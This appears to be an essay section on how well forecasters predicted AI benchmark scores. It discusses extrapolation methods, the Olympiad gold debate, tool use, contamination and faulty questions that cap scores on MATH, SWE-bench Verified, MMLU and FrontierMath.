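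The RE-Bench forecast isn't a fair comparison. There were no public results for systems carefully tuned for the test, so the researchers could forecast only what a model would score with a basic set-up. A forecast that doesn't specify the set-up can be 30 points off even if it is right about the models. With the researchers' own simple software, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, while the best public system using the same model solved 62.2%. For January 2026, they expected 54% from simple set-ups and 87% from the best ones.

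The researchers also warned that their forecasts might be too low because their method ignored the gains from letting a model think longer before it answers. The forecasts were too low for Cybench but not for SWE-bench Verified.

### How far can the line be extended?

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested how well models trained with little compute predict the score of a model trained with much more. The predictions were useful when the largest of the low-compute models had at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. In that range, the error in the logarithm of the pass rate levelled off at about 10%, which for a model that solves 50% of the problems means a prediction between about 47% and 54%. When all the low-compute models fell below that range, the errors grew and the fitted curve became unreliable.

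The 2021 extrapolation on MATH extended a trend from models with at most 175 billion parameters to one with 10^35 parameters, nearly 24 orders of magnitude more. The method was sound enough for predicting the score of the next model trained in the same way, but almost useless for predicting when the record would reach 40%.

The S-shaped curve has held up well. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) fitted one to the best scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, using leading commercial models whose compute is known. A much more flexible curve gave largely the same result. But a curve can fit past scores well and still have the wrong slope for next year.

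None of these methods helps with a benchmark that nobody has tried yet. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Look Before You Leap*, asked language models to predict scores from a written description of the test and how it was run, with names and results removed. On 1,523 results from papers published in 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 was wrong by 14.6 points on average, compared with 23 points for guessing the average score every time. Most of the other models they tried did little better than that guess.

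So a test's description helps predict how hard it will be for today's models. But an error of about 15 points is large, and the experiment didn't involve predicting the scores of future models. Someone forecasting MATH in 2021 already knew the current score, and the difficulty was predicting how it would change.

### Was Olympiad gold predictable?

AI systems reached gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The XPT's superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance. One online commenter used a short calculation from METR's time horizons to argue that the result "was predictable".

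OpenAI's o3 could complete software tasks of about 20 minutes with 80% reliability. It had been released three months earlier, and the commenter added six months for the delay between building a model and releasing it. The time horizon had recently been doubling about every four months, which the commenter shortened to three for mathematics because answers are easier to check. Nine months of progress therefore meant three doublings, from 20 minutes to 160. Contestants have an average of 90 minutes per problem, and gold required 35 of 42 points, or 83%, so a system with 80% reliability at 160 minutes had a good chance.

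Another reader objected that "was predictable" is a suspicious phrase, because anyone can adjust a calculation once they know the answer. This one has several adjustable parts, and the conclusion depends on them:

| Months of progress since o3 | Months per doubling | Resulting time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 160 minutes |
| 9 | 4 | 95 minutes |
| 9 | 7 (roughly the long-run pace) | 49 minutes |
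| 3 | 4 | 34 minutes |

Only the first row is well above 90 minutes. Each of the commenter's choices is defensible, but they all raise the result, and someone who expected failure could have defended the other rows just as easily.

The objector also built a pessimistic version from a different starting point. In May 2025, Google's Deep Think scored about 50% on the US Mathematical Olympiad. Going from 50% to 80% reliability on tasks of the same length takes roughly a fourfold increase in time horizon, or two doublings. At three months per doubling, Deep Think would not have reached 80% until November. The same kind of rule therefore gave forecasts of both success and failure in July.

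The commenter replied that they had also predicted the gold medal in advance from METR's research. The calculation alone doesn't answer the objection, as a dated forecast would. It does support the weaker and probably correct claim that a gold medal was reasonable to expect by mid-2025.

Somebody then asked for a falsifiable prediction. The OSWorld record was 45% at the time, and extending the rule to the end of 2025 gave about 80%. The commenter thought the record would be above 80% by then, depending on when companies released new models. The result was 72.6%. In log-odds, a forecast of 80% was too high by 0.41, compared with 0.57 for the volunteers' forecasts. However, the volunteers had made theirs at least six months earlier.

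The same commenter made a bolder prediction, still open, that the 50% time horizon would double every three months from three hours in July 2025. It would then reach about 24 hours by April 2026 and about 200 hours by early 2027. The commenter considered 200 hours long enough for most tasks at a leading AI laboratory. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 was "at least 16 hours", which is consistent with this prediction and with considerably slower growth.

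## How the scores were counted, and whether the benchmarks were sound

The comparisons so far assume that the reported scores are accurate. But a score can be too high because a model used a calculator or had already seen the problems, and too low because some of the official answers are wrong. Scores that are too high make forecasters look more pessimistic than they were, and scores that are too low make them look less so.

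### Calculators and code

On 15 August 2023, six weeks after the deadline for the second round of forecasts, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023) reported a score of 84.3% on MATH in *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter with Code-based Self-Verification*. They tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run Python programs while it worked. They report scores of 42.2% for GPT-4 without this tool and 69.7% for the version with it. They then told the model to check each answer with more code and to try again if the check failed. The 84.3% score came from also taking a vote among several attempts, with verified answers counting for more.

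Code prevents a model from making arithmetic errors, but on some competition problems it can also replace the reasoning. Many answers in the AIME, one of the competitions MATH draws on, are whole numbers below 1,000, so a short program can often find the answer by trying every possibility.

In the comments on *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, readers disagreed about whether the result should count. One person who had helped collect the human scores for MATH said it shouldn't, because the competitions ban calculators and the human test-takers hadn't used them. He accepted calculators on MMLU, since many of the exams behind it allow them. Another reader pointed out that the Metaculus question didn't seem to forbid code. A third argued that a calculator runs on the same hardware as the model, and that a model could in principle contain its own calculator. The reply was that no-calculator exams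 still allow mental arithmetic.

Both sides had a point. A test of what AI systems can do should let them use code, because users can let them do so in practice. But a forecast is about a particular test, and a problem that takes insight to solve by hand may take very little insight with a computer.

Somebody added the no-calculator rule in early 2022, in the comments on the Metaculus question about the best MATH score before 2025. That question had opened on 13 December 2021, so the earliest forecasters may not have known about the rule. The person who defended the rule in 2023 conceded that the newer Metaculus question, about scores in June 2023 and June 2025, might not include it.

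Reasoning models soon scored high enough to make the argument irrelevant. The older question resolved at 94.8%, the score OpenAI had announced for o1 in September 2024. *simple-evals*, OpenAI's public collection of test code and results, lists scores of up to 98.2% for later models working without tools. In October 2025, Metaculus still hadn't resolved the June 2025 part of the newer question, but the 84.3% could no longer affect the result.

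The rule could have affected the June 2024 result, which the Hypermind crowd had forecast at 31%. A version of GPT-4o from May 2024 scored 76.6%, so the crowd was at least 45 points too low even if scores obtained by running code are excluded. Neither Minerva nor the GPT-4 model that set the June 2023 record used a calculator, so tools explain none of the MATH misses in the first two rounds.

### Two scores from the same model

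Lightman and colleagues had GPT-4 write up to 1,860 solutions to each problem. Taking the most common answer gave the official June 2023 result of 69.6%. Letting a second model choose the best solution gave 78.2%, but that score didn't count.

MATH comes with 7,500 problems for training and 5,000 for testing. The researchers worried that the second model would fit the training problems too closely, so they moved 4,500 of the test problems into the training set and tested on the remaining 500. This broke the forecasting question's rule against training on test problems. The 69.6% score was within the rule, because the only MATH solutions GPT-4 had been trained on were for the original training problems.

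The second model trained on 60% more problems than the rule allowed, but not on the 500 used to test it, so its 78.2% wasn't inflated in the way the rule was meant to prevent. If the score had counted, all three forecasts made in 2022 would have been too low: Hypermind's by 14.1 points, Steinhardt's by 5.2 and Metaculus's by 4.2. Under the strict rule, Steinhardt's and Metaculus's forecasts were slightly too high.

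Researchers disagreed about the record score. In August 2023, Zhou and colleagues gave the previous best as 53.9%, although OpenAI had published higher scores in May. Someone who resolved the question from Zhou's paper alone would have concluded that Steinhardt and Metaculus had overpredicted by about 20 points.

### MATH-500

The 500 test problems that OpenAI kept back are now a common benchmark called MATH-500. Lightman and colleagues chose them "uniformly at random" and kept them back so they could train on the other test problems. The 500 closely match the full test in their mix of subjects and difficulty levels. Some forum posts wrongly describe them as the hardest problems in MATH, chosen because the full test had become too easy.

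Another subset, Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5*, uses all 1,324 test problems with the highest difficulty rating. These are about 26% of the full test, so a random sample of 500 should include about 130 of them.

A score on MATH-500 is therefore a fair estimate of a score on the full test, but it has a margin of error. For a sample of n problems and a score of p, the standard error is:

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.696 × 0.304 / 500) ≈ 2.1 points

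The margin at 95% confidence is about twice that, or 4 points. On all 5,000 problems, the record-setting GPT-4 model could easily have scored anywhere from 66% to 74%. Steinhardt's forecast of 73% is inside this range and Metaculus's 74% is at its edge, so their small errors may be due to which 500 problems OpenAI happened to keep. Hypermind's 64.1% is below the range, so it was probably too low whichever problems OpenAI kept.

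The margin of error is small compared with the misses on the 2021 forecasts. It is about 2 points for a score of 94.8%, while the crowd's forecast for June 2025 was more than 40 points too low. OpenAI has used MATH-500 for o1 and every later model, according to its notes in *simple-evals*, so the 94.8% probably comes from the smaller set too.

MATH-500 could still favour later models, because OpenAI published the step-by-step judgements it had used to train the second model, including those on the 4,500 other test problems. Developers can train on these without using the 500 problems in MATH-500. The original forecasting rules would make a model trained this way ineligible, but outsiders usually can't tell whether a company has done it. Any benefit would make the forecasts look slightly more pessimistic than they were.

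### Had the models seen the problems?

Contamination means that test problems, or close copies of them, were in a model's training text. It can happen by accident, because several websites discuss MATH problems and their solutions, and developers collect much of their training text from the web. Minerva seems especially at risk, since Google trained it on web pages full of mathematical notation.

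OpenAI searched its mathematical training text for MATH problems and removed those it found. Lightman and colleagues admit that this can miss reworded problems. They saw no clear signs of memorisation in the solutions they read, but couldn't rule it out.

A better check is to change the problems. In the Minerva paper, Google researchers took 20 MATH problems that the model had answered correctly and changed either the wording or the numbers. A model that had memorised the answers should have done much worse on the new versions, but Minerva did not do clearly better on the originals. Twenty problems is a small sample, though it should be enough to reveal very widespread memorisation.

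For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) wrote more than 1,000 new problems to match the style and difficulty of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, but the leading models showed little or no drop.

Scores can drop further when the changes make a problem harder. In *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Huang, Guo and colleagues altered 279 of the hardest MATH problems so that the original solution method no longer worked. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 16 points lower on the altered problems. Some of that loss may come from memorised methods and some from the added difficulty, so 16 points is better treated as an upper limit on the effect of contamination than as an estimate.

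Lightman and colleagues also tested their system on 234 questions from exams too recent to be in its training text. By majority vote, GPT-4 answered 61.3% of them correctly. It scored 32.8% on the 84 questions from the AMC 10 and AMC 12, two of the competitions MATH draws on, almost 37 points below its MATH score.

That gap is about as large as the Hypermind crowd's miss in 2022, but it doesn't show that memorisation explains the whole miss. MATH also contains many easier problems, including some in prealgebra, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. The second model scored 53.2% on the AMC, 20 points higher than the first, on questions that neither model could have memorised.

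It is also possible to work out how much memorisation the 2022 miss would require. Suppose Minerva had memorised the answers to a share m of the test and could solve only 12.7% of the rest, as the crowd had forecast for the whole test. Its score would then be:

m + (1 − m) × 12.7% = 50.3%

This gives m = 43%, the share of test problems whose answers Minerva would have had to memorise. Its results on altered problems make memorisation on that scale very unlikely. Memorisation also poorly explains the 17 points that Minerva gained from voting, because a model that has memorised an answer should usually give it on the first attempt.

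Even if contamination inflated Minerva's MATH score by 16 points, as much as o1-mini lost on the altered problems, the corrected score would still be 21 points above the forecast. Contamination may explain some of that forecast's error, but it can't explain most of it.

Strictly, accidental contamination doesn't excuse an inaccurate forecast, because forecasters were predicting the score that somebody would report. A forecaster who expected leaks should have predicted a higher score. Contamination matters more to anyone using the miss to measure how much faster AI improved than people expected.

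Later benchmarks differ in how exposed they are to leaks. The problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* are unpublished, which makes accidental leaks much less likely. SWE-bench Verified is highly exposed because its problems and their solutions come from public software projects.

### Faulty questions and score ceilings

If an official answer is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly gets no credit. Faulty questions therefore put a ceiling on the score that even a perfect system should reach:

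| Benchmark | Share of questions with faults | Score if a model fails all of these and solves the rest | Recorded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | about 6.5% | 93.5% | 93.3% (o3, 2025) |
| SWE-bench Verified | at least 16.4% | 83.6% | 80.9% (end of 2025) |
| FrontierMath, original version | up to 42% | 58% | 40.7% (end of 2025) |

These ceilings aren't strict, because a model can still give the expected answer to a faulty question by luck or from memory.

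The MMLU figure comes from *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024), for which people rechecked a sample of questions from all 57 subjects. They found wrong official answers, questions with more than one correct answer and questions too unclear to answer. Virology was the worst subject, with faults in 57% of the questions they checked.

o3's score, from *simple-evals*, is almost exactly at this ceiling. Forecasters who underpredicted MMLU therefore look better than they should. The superforecasters in the XPT gave only a 5% chance of a score above about 90% in 2024, and the faulty questions left room for a result only about 3 points higher than that.

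The faults also make Hypermind's MMLU forecast for 2023 look more accurate than it was. Its error in log-odds is 0.88 if the highest achievable score is taken to be 100%, but 1.26 if it is taken to be 93.5%.

MATH has a much higher ceiling. A model has scored 98.2% on MATH-500, so a strong model can match the given answers to all but about 2% of those problems. Faulty problems therefore had almost no effect on the comparisons with forecasts of 12.7% or 52%.

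### SWE-bench Verified

The volunteers' median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 7 points too high, possibly in part because some of the test's problems are faulty. Epoch AI doubted this explanation when it reviewed the survey, because earlier analyses had estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty, which would still allow scores of at least 90%.

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit that found far more faults. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems OpenAI examined had tests that rejected correct solutions.

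Epoch AI's range is for the whole benchmark, while OpenAI's 59.4% is only for problems that models often failed. Problems whose tests reject correct solutions are much more likely to be in that group, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to all 500 problems.

The choice of sample explains only part of the difference. OpenAI's percentage corresponds to 82 faulty problems. Even if the 362 problems outside its sample had no faults, those 82 would be 16.4% of the benchmark, well above Epoch AI's range. The rest of the difference may come from stricter standards for what counts as a fault.

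A ceiling of 83.6% would explain why the record stopped near 81%, which had puzzled Epoch AI. It would also mean that the volunteers had forecast a score that even a perfect programmer would be unlikely to reach. In that case, they were wrong partly because they did not notice that the test was faulty, and their error is weaker evidence that they expected too much from the models.

Contamination, by contrast, raises scores. Between them, the models that Epoch AI tested solved 87% of the problems, or about 435. Only 418 are outside the faulty group, so together the models must have passed at least 17 faulty ones. A model can pass a faulty problem by happening to write the solution that the tests expect, or by having seen that solution in training. OpenAI's audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems. Without a clean version of the benchmark, we can't tell whether faulty tests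 lowered scores more than contamination raised them.

Passing the tests also doesn't guarantee good code. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog cited a METR finding that the maintainers of these software projects would reject roughly half of the solutions that pass. This makes the score a weaker measure of usefulness, but doesn't affect whether the volunteers forecast it correctly.

### The FrontierMath correction

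Forecasters knew that FrontierMath had some faulty problems but seem to have underestimated how many. The Metaculus question *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*, which resolved as no, gives an error rate of "probably 10%" as one reason to expect a lower score. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of all problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

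The 58% ceiling in the table is the worst case, because some corrections may have only clarified the wording without changing the answer. If the ceiling was that low, the best system at the end of 2025, which scored 40.7%, had solved about 70% of the sound problems. The volunteers' median of 40% would still be an accurate forecast of the reported score, but they would have underestimated how good the models were at mathematics.

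The correction also makes it harder to judge the LEAP experts' median forecast of 75% for 2030, which refers to the original problems. If many of the official answers in that version are wrong, even a model that solved every problem correctly might not score 75%. Its score on the corrected problems could easily be higher, and comparing that score with the forecast would make the experts look more pessimistic than they were.
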